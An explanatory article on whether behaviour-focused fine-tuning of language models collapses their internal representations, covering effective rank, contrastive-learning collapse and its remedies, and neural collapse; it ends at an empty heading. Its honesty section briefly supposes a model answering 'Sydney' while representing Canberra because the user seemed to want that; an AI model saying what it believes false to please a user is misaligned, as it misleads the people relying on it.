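# Does fine-tuning for behaviour collapse a language model's representations and damage its knowledge and honesty?

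## What would it mean for fine-tuning to collapse a model's representations?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. Developers build one in two phases. In pretraining, the network learns to predict an enormous body of text, which gives it most of its knowledge about the world. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training covers all later training, and turns the base model into an assistant that follows instructions, refuses some requests and replies in a way people like. Behaviour-targeted fine-tuning is the part of post-training that aims to shape this kind of behaviour rather than add knowledge or skills.

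A language model computes long lists of numbers, called internal representations, as it turns a prompt into a reply. According to one hypothesis, fine-tuning a model for good behaviour might squeeze these representations into fewer independent patterns of variation. The model might then lose facts and shades of uncertainty, leaving it less knowledgeable, more overconfident or less honest than the base model it came from. *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains the closest published statement of this idea. It proposes that excessive concentration of representations predicts poorer calibration (a worse match between confidence and accuracy), weaker results outside the training domain and more trouble learning later tasks. The full hypothesis goes further than the paper by including honesty.

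### Counting the dimensions in use

A hidden state, or representation, is the vector that a model computes for one token at one layer, often with several thousand entries. Each hidden state is a point in a space with one dimension per entry, so a few thousand of them, collected from different inputs, form a cloud. The hypothesis that fine-tuning collapses representations is about the shape of this cloud.

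The shape of the cloud is usually described by its covariance matrix. To compute it, we subtract the average hidden state from each hidden state, stack the results as the rows of a table H, and take C = HᵀH / n, where n is the number of rows. The eigenvectors of C are the perpendicular axes of the cloud, and each eigenvalue λ is the variance along its axis. In three dimensions, a cigar-shaped cloud has one large eigenvalue, while a pancake-shaped cloud has two large ones and a third near zero. The ordinary rank of C is the number of eigenvalues above zero, but it is of little use on real data because noise makes nearly all of them slightly positive.

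In 2007 Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank*, proposed a graded count for problems in signal processing. In the covariance version, one divides each eigenvalue by the sum of them all, which gives shares p₁, p₂ and so on that add up to one, and then computes

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

The negated sum is the Shannon entropy of the shares, and the exponential converts it into an effective number of dimensions. Their example is a 4×4 matrix whose rows grow more alike as a correlation ρ rises. Its effective rank is 4 at ρ = 0 but only about 1.5 by their formula at ρ = 0.9, although its ordinary rank is still 4.

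A second measure, the participation ratio, is computed from the eigenvalues λᵢ as (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ². *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) explains it as a soft count of the eigenvalues. If D eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio is D, and adding one tiny eigenvalue barely changes it. The participation ratio never exceeds the effective rank, as *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) shows. Liu and colleagues report both because the effective rank responds to the many small eigenvalues, while the participation ratio responds mostly to the few large ones.

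Four dimensions are enough to see how these measures can mislead.

| Eigenvalues | Total variance | Effective rank | Participation ratio | Effective rank from singular values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 10, 1, 1, 1 | 13 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| 1, 1, 0.01, 0.01 | 2.02 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.7 |

Take the eigenvalues 10, 1, 1, 1. Their shares are 10/13 and three times 1/13, the entropy is 0.79, and exp(0.79) is about 2.2. Compared with the even cloud, effective rank has nearly halved, yet no direction has lost anything. One direction has gained variance and the other three are exactly as wide as before. With the eigenvalues 1, 1, 0.01, 0.01 the effective rank is almost the same, about 2.1, but now two directions have kept only a hundredth of their variance. So a report that "effective rank fell from 4 to 2" is compatible with added variance and with faded information, and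 only the eigenvalues before division by their sum can tell these apart. (Even "faded" is weaker than "erased". A direction with variance 0.01 still separates one input from another unless noise drowns it, and a later layer can amplify it again.)

Added variance can make representations look collapsed in real language models. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) studied the middle layers, where the hidden states of a text seem to shrink to almost a single dimension. They traced the effect to one outlier, the marker that opens the text, whose hidden state grows by a factor of a thousand or more. They also proved that if the squared length of that vector is c times the summed squared lengths of all the others, the leading direction holds at least c/(c+1) of the spectrum. At c = 100 that is 99 per cent, whatever the other vectors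 are. When they removed the step that inflates the marker in Llama 3 8B, the entropy stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 instead of dropping to 0.02. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) had earlier reported a related problem, in which a handful of "rogue dimensions" dominates the cosine similarity between tokens and can make the whole space look narrow.

The choice of tokens therefore matters. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) uses only the last token of each input, which excludes the opening marker. Liu and colleagues pool many tokens per text.

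Papers also use different formulas under the same name. In *RankMe*, a study of image models, Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) compute the entropy from the singular values of the embedding matrix. Li and colleagues borrow the name RankMe but use covariance eigenvalues, which for centred data are proportional to the squares of those singular values. Squaring exaggerates the differences between values, so the result can be 2.2 with eigenvalues but 3.4 with singular values, as the last column of the table shows. Figures from the two papers therefore can't be compared directly. Garrido and colleagues advise comparing only different runs of the same method.

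The measured participation ratio also depends on sample size. Chun and colleagues derive an approximate rule: 1/(measured ratio) ≈ 1/(true ratio) + 1/P + 1/Q, where P is the number of inputs and Q is the number of recorded neurons. Anyone who has a model's weights can record every neuron, so the number of inputs is the main concern. Ignoring the neuron term, a cloud with a true ratio of 100 has a measured ratio of about 50 with 100 inputs and about 91 with 1,000. Two checkpoints of a model are comparable only if the researcher runs the same number of inputs through both, and preferably the same inputs.

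### The training in question

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates what post-training changes. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then continues with state governors, executive orders and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops. Both models recall the fact but use it differently.

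Four methods do most of this work.

- *Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)* trains the model to imitate example replies, token by token, with the same kind of loss as pretraining.
- *Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF)* starts from people's rankings of replies. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict the rankings, and the language model then learns to write replies that score well. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it to build InstructGPT, and people preferred the outputs of their 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters.
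- *Direct preference optimization (DPO)* dispenses with the reward model. It works on pairs of replies and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one, with a frozen reference model as the baseline.
- *Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR)* lets the model attempt tasks whose outcome, in the words of *What Broke & Why* (2026), "a program, not a person, not a learned judge, checks": whether the mathematical answer matches, or the software passes its tests.

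Whether fine-tuning is behaviour-targeted depends on its purpose rather than its method. SFT qualifies when it trains a model on refusals or a friendly tone, but not when it trains on mathematics or code. RLHF and DPO qualify when they are used, as they usually are, to fit a model to people's preferences. RLVR mostly doesn't qualify, because it rewards correct answers. The purest case is what Lambert calls character training, which changes a model's weights to give it a stable personality and manner. Training sequences that mix purposes need careful interpretation. For example, Liu and colleagues train one model on general instructions, mathematics, code and refusals in turn, and only the instruction and refusal stages bear directly on the hypothesis.

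Researchers disagree about whether such training changes a model deeply enough to damage it. According to the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, a model learns nearly all its knowledge in pretraining, and alignment only teaches it which format to use with people. If that is entirely right, there is little reason to expect alignment to make a model lose facts. Lambert thinks it is wrong, because base models trained with reinforcement learning on some mathematics problems learn to write out long chains of reasoning and then score higher on a range of reasoning tests. That evidence comes from RLVR, however, so training for style and refusal could still be shallow. Lambert also accepts that a milder view, that post-training draws out what the base model already had, probably fits lighter training recipes.

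### Four things called collapse

The word "collapse" covers at least four events, and evidence for one often passes for evidence of another.

*Complete collapse* means that every input produces the same vector, so the representation carries no information. Effective rank does not detect a cloud of vectors shrinking uniformly towards this point. Roy and Vetterli proved that multiplying a matrix by any nonzero constant leaves its effective rank unchanged, so a cloud that contracts to a thousandth of its former width keeps the same score. In real data, too, a tightly bunched cloud can vary in many directions. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, collected metaphors from 15 language models on twelve topics and turned each reply into a vector with a separate embedding model. Within each model, replies about time were the most tightly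 bunched of the twelve topics. By effective rank and participation ratio, the same topic ranked close to the most diverse, because the small remaining variation was spread across many directions.

The hypothesis requires *dimensional collapse*, in which the vectors still differ from one another but spread over far fewer dimensions than are available. Researchers know it best from contrastive learning, a way of training image models by comparing examples, which can itself cause the collapse.

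*Neural collapse* occurs in classifiers trained for a long time. The representations of each class's examples converge on their mean, and the class means become equally distant from each other. This removes variation within each class and separates the classes as cleanly as possible, which is why *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes it as often beneficial.

In *output collapse*, the model concentrates probability on a few replies or options. This can happen without any change in its hidden states. For example, if a model scores two candidate words at 2 and 1, their probabilities are 73 and 27 per cent. Doubling the scores changes the probabilities to 88 and 12 per cent but leaves the hidden states the same. Liu and colleagues also allow that a training stage could sharply raise a model's confidence without changing the rank of its hidden states.

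The metaphor study helps show how little output collapse can prove about a model's representations. Of 750 replies about time, 80.5 per cent compared it to a river. An earlier paper had called such uniformity an "Artificial Hivemind" and concluded that only a change in training could fix it. Schaeffer and colleagues dispute much of the evidence. The earlier paper treated pairs of replies that passed a similarity threshold of 0.8 as a sign of convergence, but between 20 and 32 per cent of pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas also passed it. Some effect remains, since the earlier paper's same-prompt pairs passed the threshold two to three times as often. However, changing the prompt reliably made the replies more diverse. The models could still produce the alternatives, which makes it unlikely that training had deleted them. The study did not examine the hidden states of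 the models that wrote the metaphors, though, so it can neither support nor refute a claim about their dimensions.

"Model collapse", which Xie and Hu review, is the decline of generative models when each generation trains on text or images that earlier models produced. It is a different problem from the collapse of a model's representations during fine-tuning.

### Knowledge, calibration and honesty

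The supposed victims of collapse need definitions as strict as those of collapse itself.

*Knowledge* means facts the model can give in answer to some reasonable question, even if the first wording fails. A fact may also be encoded in the hidden states without appearing in the reply. To look for it there, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property, such as whether a statement is true, from the hidden states.

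*Calibration* is agreement between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, 70 per cent of the answers it gives with 70 per cent confidence are right. Confidence may be the probability the model computes for its answer or a percentage it states in words. Researchers usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the answers into bins by confidence and average the gap between each bin's average confidence and its accuracy, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it.

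Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 50 of them its confidence is 0.9 and it gets 35 right, an accuracy of 0.7. On the other 50 its confidence is 0.6 and it gets 25 right, an accuracy of 0.5. The model is overconfident by 0.2 on the first group and 0.1 on the second, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15.

Relabelling every 0.9 as 0.7 and every 0.6 as 0.5 reduces the ECE to zero, though the model has learned nothing new. The relabelling does not change the model's *discrimination*, the degree to which confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of the scale of the confidence values. A common measure of discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. In this example it is 0.60 before and after the relabelling. A model that reported 0.6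 on all 100 questions would also have an ECE of zero, since it gets 60 right, but its discrimination would be 0.5, no better than chance.

If training destroys information about uncertainty, as the collapse hypothesis implies, discrimination should fall, and no relabelling can restore it. But ECE rises even when training only stretches the scale, which a simple correction repairs, so readers can't distinguish the two cases in papers that report ECE alone.

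A model is *truthful* when what it says is true, and *honest* when it says what it internally represents as true. If a model represents Sydney as the capital of Australia and answers "Sydney", it is honest but wrong. If it represents Canberra as the capital but answers "Sydney", perhaps because the user seemed to want that answer, it is dishonest. If it represents Sydney as the capital but answers "Canberra", it is truthful by luck. Tests that compare replies with the facts measure only truthfulness. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT became more truthful after RLHF, which counts against any claim that such training always harms truthfulness but doesn't show how it affects honesty.

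If a fact is no longer in the model's representations, a false reply about it is a mistake, not a lie. Dishonesty in the sense above requires the model to still represent the truth, so the information has survived in every clear case of dishonesty. The collapse hypothesis can therefore explain dishonesty only if it is more specific about where the loss happens, for example in late layers, after the point where a probe can still find the truth.

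### The chain of three links

The hypothesis is that behaviour-targeted fine-tuning lowers the dimensionality of a model's representations, that this removes information, and that the missing information results in lost knowledge, worse calibration or less honesty. All three claims must hold. Finding that dimensionality fell and overconfidence rose in the same model does not show that one led to the other, because the training could have produced both separately.

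A fair test of the claim that training lowers dimensionality runs the same texts through the model before and after training and compares the same tokens at the same layers. Liu and colleagues want confidence intervals over repeated runs and a comparison with an equal amount of general instruction tuning. That comparison isolates the effect specific to, say, refusal training. Attributing the drop to behaviour-targeted training as a whole would also require a comparison with an equal amount of other training, such as training on ordinary text. A fall in both effective rank and participation ratio would confirm the claim if the raw eigenvalues also showed variance shrinking along some directions. The claim fails if rank holds steady or rises, if it falls just as far in the control, or if the drop disappears when a single outlying token is left out.

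Probes can test whether lower dimensionality removes information. They must be trained afresh on the fine-tuned model, since a fact may have moved to a new direction where an old probe would miss it. If these probes are less accurate on facts that fresh probes recover from the base model, that would be good evidence of loss. Equal accuracy after a real fall in rank would show that rank can fall without the loss of those facts. This is quite possible, because the faded directions may have carried only differences of wording. Liu and colleagues also mention that a training stage could reduce rank while making different domains easier to separate. Image models offer some support for a link between lower rank and lost information, since Garrido and colleagues found that high rank was necessary, though not sufficient, for good performance in them.

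The last claim is that missing information causes the visible harm. If so, the model should fail on questions about the same facts that have become unreadable in its hidden states, and its confidence should separate right answers from wrong ones less well where the information about uncertainty has gone. Three findings would count against the claim: a reworded prompt that recovers the fact, a single rescaling of the model's confidence that corrects its overconfidence, or a probe that finds the true answer in the hidden states when the model gives a false one. The best evidence for the claim would come from preventing the loss of dimensions during training and finding that this also prevents the harm. The model must still learn the intended behaviour for this result to count, because anything that weakens the training will also weaken its side effects.

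## Why does contrastive learning lose dimensions, and what prevents it?

Researchers who train image models have run experiments close to the one just described. They noticed that their networks were losing dimensions and changed the training to prevent this, after which the networks usually recognised objects better. Much of this work concerns contrastive learning, where the loss is simple enough that researchers can show mathematically why dimensions disappear.

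### Pulling views together, pushing images apart

Contrastive learning trains a network on unlabelled images. The training program makes two altered copies of each image, called views, for instance by cropping it at random, shifting its colours or blurring it. The network turns each view into a vector. Training pulls the vectors for two views of the same image together and pushes the vectors for different images apart, so the network has to ignore the alterations and respond to whatever distinguishes that image from the rest. Balestriero, Ibrahim and colleagues (2023), in *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning*, trace this kind of loss back to 1993 and count SimCLR among its most prominent modern descendants.

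SimCLR has an encoder, which produces the vector that people will later use, and a projector, a small network that converts that vector into a second one, to which the loss applies. After training, researchers discard the projector. Vision papers call the encoder's output the representation and the projector's output the embedding, and it matters a lot which of the two collapses.

SimCLR's loss, InfoNCE, amounts to a multiple-choice question. Given one view, with embedding zᵢ, the network must pick out the other view of the same image, z′ᵢ, from among views of other images, zⱼ:

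loss = −ln [ exp s(zᵢ, z′ᵢ) / ( exp s(zᵢ, z′ᵢ) + Σⱼ exp s(zᵢ, zⱼ) ) ]

Here s measures similarity. In SimCLR it is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, divided by a constant called the temperature. Suppose the batch holds two other images. If the true partner has similarity 2 and the others have 0, the fraction is 0.79 and the loss is 0.24. If every view gets the same embedding, all three candidates have equal similarity, so the fraction is 1/3 and the loss rises to ln 3, about 1.10. The loss therefore penalizes complete collapse.

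The repulsion should also keep every dimension in use, because more dimensions let embeddings sit farther apart, which should lower the loss. A cosine ignores length, so we can treat all embeddings as having length one. In one dimension only two such vectors exist, +1 and −1, so at least two of any three images must share an embedding. In two dimensions three images can sit 120 degrees apart, and in three dimensions four images can all be the same distance from one another.

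Hua, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Decorrelation in Self-Supervised Learning*, named dimensional collapse after studying training that only pulled views together, without any repulsion. They gave the projector two outputs so that they could plot the embeddings of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and every image landed on a single point. When they used batch normalisation to give each output a variance of one across the batch, the point stretched into a line. Both outputs now had the required variance, but each could be computed from the other. The same thing happened with 128 outputs, where the average correlation between outputs was 0.99. The training loss did not reveal either problem. It was 0 for the collapsed point, 7 for the correlated outputs and 39 once they had removed the correlations, although the last network had by far the most useful representations.

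Jing et al. (2021) showed that contrastive learning loses dimensions too, despite the repulsion. They trained SimCLR with 128-dimensional embeddings and computed the singular values of the embeddings' covariance matrix. About 30 had dropped to zero, according to the team's own account, Meta AI's *Understanding and mitigating dimensional collapse in contrastive learning methods* (2022). The size of the effect depends on the set-up. *Self-Supervised Learning with an Information Maximization Criterion* (2022) reports only eight zeros out of 128 for SimCLR on CIFAR-10, but with most of the variance in the first 50 directions. In *On the duality between contrastive and non-contrastive self-supervised learning* (2022), 512-dimensional embeddings collapsed at around 256 dimensions.

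### When alterations outweigh the differences between images

Jing and colleagues found two causes. The first appears even in a network with a single linear layer, z = Wx, where x lists the features of a view and W is the matrix of weights. Similarity here is minus half the squared distance between two embeddings, and aᵢⱼ is image j's share of InfoNCE's denominator. The derivation has four steps.

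1. Differentiating the loss shows that training pushes image j away from image i with strength aᵢⱼ, and pulls i's partner closer with strength Σⱼ aᵢⱼ. Push and pull carry the same total weight. Once the network picks the partner with near certainty, every aᵢⱼ is close to zero and learning stops.
2. If two inputs differ by u, half their squared distance after the layer is ½|Wu|², and its gradient with respect to W is Wuuᵀ.
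3. Adding up all the pushes and pulls, gradient descent changes the weights as dW/dt = WX, with X = Σᵢⱼ aᵢⱼ [ (xᵢ − xⱼ)(xᵢ − xⱼ)ᵀ − (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)ᵀ ].
4. If X stays fixed, the solution is W(t) = W(0)exp(Xt). Along an eigenvector of X with eigenvalue μ, training multiplies the weights by exp(μt).

The first product inside X measures how much images differ from one another, and the second measures how much the alterations change a single image. Where the second is larger, μ is negative and the weights decay towards zero.

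Suppose there are two features, shape and brightness, and the alterations change brightness a lot and shape only a little. The values below are for shares aᵢⱼ that add up to one.

| | Shape | Brightness |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared difference between images | 2 | 2 |
| Mean squared change from the alterations | 0.5 | 3 |
| Eigenvalue μ of X | 1.5 | −1 |
| Weight at t = 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Weight at t = 1 | 4.5 | 0.37 |
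| Weight at t = 2 | 20.1 | 0.14 |

If both features have the same variance in the data, effective rank falls from 2 to barely above 1 by t = 2. Part of that fall comes from the growth of shape, but the variance of brightness in the embedding has also shrunk to about 1/55 of its starting value. The person who chose to scramble brightness wanted the network to ignore it, so losing it does harm only if a later task needs it.

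However, this cause does not operate with large batches and uniform weights aᵢⱼ, as slides for a talk at VALSE (2022), a Chinese computer vision seminar, mention in passing. This is because SimCLR alters every view, including the views of other images. Suppose brightness has variance 1 across the original images and each alteration adds random variation with variance 1.5. The squared difference in brightness then averages 3 between two views of one image and 2 + 3 = 5 between views of different images. The eigenvalue is 5 − 3 = 2, so the weight on brightness grows. Strong alterations alone are therefore not enough to make it decay. The loss also has to give most of its weight to pairs of images that lie close together. InfoNCE does give closer pairs more weight, since aᵢⱼ is largest for the nearest images.

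### When small directions fall behind

The second cause needs at least two layers and operates when the alterations are mild enough that X has no negative eigenvalues. With z = W₂W₁x, the gradients become dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀW₂W₁X and dW₂/dt = W₂W₁XW₁ᵀ, so each layer's growth now depends on the other's size.

Any matrix stretches its input by certain factors, its singular values, along certain perpendicular directions. Jing and colleagues prove that during training the two layers line up: the directions in which the first layer sends its output become the directions along which the second layer stretches. Each direction then runs through the network as a separate channel. If its two stretch factors are σ₁ and σ₂, they grow as

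dσ₁/dt = μσ₂²σ₁ and dσ₂/dt = μσ₁²σ₂,

where μ is now the value of X along that channel. If the two factors start out equal, the channel's total stretch p = σ₁σ₂ follows dp/dt = 2μp². A channel twice as strong grows four times as fast, which is twice as fast relative to its size.

Suppose two channels have μ = 1 and starting strengths of 0.25 and 0.0625, a ratio of 4 to 1. The solution is p(t) = p(0)/(1 − 2p(0)t), so at t = 1.8 the strengths are 2.5 and 0.081, a ratio of 31 to 1. In a one-layer network both would have grown by the same factor and the ratio would still be 4 to 1. Growth slows once the strong channels have moved the images far enough apart, because the shares aᵢⱼ shrink and so does X. The weak channel then stays weak, although it has grown slightly and lost nothing. The two causes therefore produce similar spectra but affect information differently, since strong alterations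 can remove a feature that was present at the start, whereas uneven growth leaves a feature faint.

Imbue, an AI company, found similar behaviour in a linear model trained with another loss, Barlow Twins, on a small sample of CIFAR-10. The model learned its directions one at a time, in discrete steps, at times that depended on their eigenvalues. If training ends early, the later directions are missing. Both analyses concern linear networks, and the proofs by Jing and colleagues also hold X fixed. They therefore explain how collapse can arise but do not predict how many dimensions a real encoder will lose.

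### What keeps dimensions in use

SimCLR already contains one remedy, the projector. Collapse is worst near the loss, so the projector takes much of the damage and is then discarded after training, though both causes of collapse remain. *Towards the Sparseness of Projection Head in Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) compared SimCLR encoders on STL-10, another set of photographs. Without a projector, many eigenvalues of the representation were zero. With a linear or nonlinear projector, the representation had full rank while the embedding had a lower one. But the same experiments found collapse in larger networks despite the projector, and in another study the projector only delayed the problem. *Rethinking Positive Pairs in Contrastive Learning* (2024) trained SimCLR for 20,000 passes through 12,000 photographs of ten dog breeds. After about 3,000 passes, accuracy began to fall and the singular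 values shrank.

Jing and colleagues reasoned that a linear projector mostly passes on a few directions of the representation, and that one could simply choose those directions. Their method, DirectCLR, drops the projector and applies the loss to one small slice of the representation vector. The other entries still carry what the earlier, trained blocks computed, because the encoder is a ResNet, a network in which each block adds its result to the vector it received. The representation as a whole keeps its full rank.

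Whitening directly equalizes the spectrum. It rotates a batch of embeddings onto its principal axes, divides each axis by its standard deviation and rotates the result back, which makes the covariance matrix the identity. A direction that is decaying under strong alterations, or lagging because it started small, then has the same variance as every other direction before the loss compares the views. Hua and colleagues used whitening to turn their line back into a plane. *Whitening for Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2020) introduced W-MSE, which whitens the embeddings and then only pulls views of the same image together. It needs no repulsion because whitening keeps the embeddings spread out.

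Zbontar, Jing and colleagues (2021), in *Barlow Twins*, use a softer version. They take the correlation Cᵢⱼ, across a batch, between entry i of one view's embedding and entry j of the other view's, and minimise

Σᵢ (1 − Cᵢᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ Cᵢⱼ².

The first term makes each entry agree across the two views. The second makes different entries uncorrelated, so it penalises an entry that copies a strong direction and pushes it to encode another feature. Correlations ignore scale, so shrinking an entry doesn't reduce the loss.

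*VICReg* (Bardes, Ponce and LeCun, 2021) replaces this scaling with a penalty on low variation. Whenever the standard deviation of an embedding entry across the batch drops below one, the loss adds a penalty equal to the shortfall. This counteracts the decay that strong alterations cause and increases the variation of entries that would otherwise lag. But because the penalty treats each entry separately, a hundred copies of one sufficiently varied entry would avoid it, and the embeddings would lie on a line, as Hua and colleagues observed. VICReg therefore also penalises the covariance between entries.

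The floor works only if its push is strong enough to resist the pull between views. Bardes and colleagues argued that it has to use the standard deviation, because a floor on the variance would lose its gradient as the embeddings shrink. Dizayee (2026) tested this in *The Standard Deviation in VICReg Buys a Safety Margin*. At the default weight both floors gave about 89.5 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, so a variance floor can work. But it stopped preventing collapse once its weight fell below about 0.4, while the standard-deviation floor held down to about 0.01. The pull between views weakens as embeddings shrink, and so does the push from the variance floor, so the balance between them barely changes. The push from the standard-deviation floor keeps its size until the spread is tiny, so even a weak one can exceed the pull. Effective rank fell gradually as either weight approached its threshold.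 *Three Necessary Principles for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (2026) found that contrastive repulsion raised effective rank without stabilising it, while an explicit regulariser held it steady except in one run where the pull between views was too strong.

Researchers usually measure the benefit of these remedies by freezing the encoder, training a linear classifier on its representations and counting how many test images the classifier labels correctly. Each row of the table compares runs within one study, and figures from different studies are not comparable.

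| Change | Images | Accuracy without (%) | Accuracy with (%) | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear projector | ImageNet | 51.5 | 61.1 | Jing and colleagues |
| Two-layer nonlinear projector | ImageNet | 51.5 | 66.5 | Jing and colleagues |
| DirectCLR, no projector | ImageNet | 51.5 | 62.7 | Jing and colleagues |
| Whitening instead of batch normalisation | CIFAR-10 | 70.9 | 84.4 | Hua and colleagues |
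| Decorrelation term of Barlow Twins | ImageNet | 57.3 | 71.4 | Zbontar and colleagues |
| Covariance term of VICReg, floor already present | ImageNet | 57.5 | 68.6 | Bardes and colleagues |

After longer training, Barlow Twins and VICReg both reached 73.2 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, compared with 69.3 per cent for SimCLR and 76.5 per cent for a network trained on the labels. VICReg collapsed completely without its variance floor.

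These large gains are good evidence that collapse was hurting the networks' performance. The number of dimensions may not explain all of the improvement, though, because every remedy also changes the gradients that the encoder receives. Linear and nonlinear projectors both left the representation with full rank on STL-10, yet the nonlinear projector improved results on ImageNet by five points more than the linear one. Something other than rank must also matter, unless the two datasets behave very differently.

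### How well effective rank predicts performance

If losing dimensions hurts performance, effective rank should predict how well an encoder will do on later tasks. Garrido and colleagues point out that a linear classifier cannot create independent directions that its input lacks, so an encoder that uses ten dimensions can't support a task that needs fifty. The theoretical benefit of higher rank levels off once the rank exceeds the number of classes.

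Garrido and colleagues tested the prediction on 110 models trained with five methods, using 11 datasets. For each setting, such as SimCLR's temperature or VICReg's covariance weight, they chose the value that gave the embeddings the highest effective rank, which takes minutes to compute and requires no labels. The resulting accuracy was on average within half a point of the accuracy they got by choosing with ImageNet's labels. They also reported exceptions. On a dataset of car models, the best VICReg encoder did not have the highest rank, and some degenerate encoders had full rank but poor accuracy.

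Later work found more exceptions, including some among models trained with the same method. Li, Efros and Pathak (2022), in *Understanding Collapse in Non-Contrastive Siamese Representation Learning*, studied SimSiam, which pulls views of the same image together without pushing different images apart. Across 22 encoders, their measure of collapse explained only 21 per cent of the variation in accuracy and the training loss explained 6 per cent, but together they explained 95 per cent. An encoder can keep many dimensions because it has learned little, or lose a few while learning a lot. Their best small encoder by one measure of accuracy was trained on 5 per cent of ImageNet and collapsed slightly, while the one trained on 1 per cent did not collapse.

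Effective rank is even less reliable for comparing models trained by different methods. Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning*, evaluated seven measures on 260 vision models. The most reliable was intrinsic dimension, which is calculated from the distances between neighbouring points rather than from the spectrum, but even its reliability depended on the architecture and training objective. They suspect that effective rank detects collapse well but is a poor measure of quality, because it counts every high-variance direction, including those that are useless for the task. In *Manekko* (2026), a study of encoders for three-dimensional medical scans, the encoder with by far the highest effective rank did worse than three others with lower rank. *Masked and Predictive Self-Supervised Pretraining for Brain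 MRI* (2026) likewise found that the order of encoders by effective rank did not match their order by how well they detected disease. These results limit the use of effective rank but do not contradict the findings of Garrido and colleagues, who had advised against comparisons of this kind.

In the most troubling exception, effective rank rose within single training runs while the encoder got worse. *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* (Kakati, 2026) generated artificial images from three known factors, two for shape and one for energy, and measured throughout training how well a linear readout could recover them from the encoder. The training method, LeJEPA, gives views of the same image similar representations and has an explicit term against collapse. In nine of ten runs, the readout improved, then abruptly got worse and never returned to its peak, while the training loss kept falling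 and effective rank rose. The checkpoint with the highest effective rank always came at or after the start of the decline. Nearly every time, the encoder lost the same combination of the three factors, while other combinations stayed readable.

The anti-collapse term had kept the projector's output close to its maximum rank, but it could not favour the factors that mattered, because a spectrum can be even regardless of which factors the output encodes. A masked autoencoder, which learns by reconstructing hidden parts of an image, did not decline on the same data, and neither did LeJEPA when the two views differed somewhat in shape. The encoders were small and the images artificial, so the experiment can't show how common such declines are. The drop also appeared with nonlinear probes, but Kakati allows that an untested readout might still recover the factors, so the experiment doesn't prove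 that the information was gone.

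## What is neural collapse, and can a language model undergo it?

Networks that learn from labels can also lose variation, in a more orderly pattern than contrastive networks. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) described this pattern in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*. They trained 480 image classifiers of three designs on seven standard datasets for 300 or 350 passes through the data, which was longer than seemed necessary. A classifier eventually labels almost every training image correctly, but its loss stays above zero because it still gives the right class a probability slightly below one. As further training brought the loss closer to zero, the last-layer representations settled into a rigid, symmetrical arrangement.

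### Four properties and a picture

A classifier's last layer turns an image's representation h into one score per class. The score for class c is w_c·h + b_c, where w_c is a vector of learned weights and b_c is a constant. The network picks the class with the highest score. Papyan and colleagues tracked four properties, each with measures that fall to zero at full collapse. C is the number of classes, and a "class mean" is the average representation of a class's training images minus the overall average.

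| Property | What happens | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Variability collapse | Training images of one class converge on their class mean | Variance within classes relative to variance between them, tr(Σ_W Σ_B⁺)/C |
| Simplex arrangement | Class means have equal lengths and lie at equal, maximal angles | Relative spread of the lengths; average gap between each pair's cosine and −1/(C−1) |
| Self-duality | Each class's weights point along its class mean | Squared distance between the weights and the means, after rescaling both sets |
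| Nearest-mean decisions | The network picks the class with the nearest mean | Share of test images on which the network and the nearest-mean rule disagree |

In the first measure, Σ_W is the covariance of images around their own class mean and Σ_B is the covariance of the class means. The plus sign marks a pseudo-inverse, which ignores directions in which the class means do not vary. Papyan and colleagues also proved that the first two properties imply the other two if the last layer is optimal for the representations it receives.

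Suppose the classes are cat, dog and truck. At full collapse, every training example of a cat is represented by the point (1, 0), every dog by (−0.5, 0.87) and every truck by (−0.5, −0.87), up to rotation and scale. The three points form an equilateral triangle. Any two are 120 degrees apart as seen from the centre, so their cosine is −1/2, which is −1/(C−1) for C = 3 classes. Four classes would form a regular tetrahedron.

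The triangle lies in a plane, even if each representation has 512 entries. In general, the collapsed cloud uses C−1 dimensions equally, so its effective rank is C−1, which is two in this example and nine for a dataset with ten classes. Neural collapse therefore causes dimensional collapse in a classifier with few classes, but the remaining dimensions are the ones that separate the classes. This may be why neural collapse often does little harm. Between the first epoch without training errors and the last epoch, test accuracy rose by a median of 0.35 percentage points, and it took larger changes to an image to make the network misclassify it. However, one network's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 65.0 to 62.4 per cent.

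### Why weight decay favours collapse

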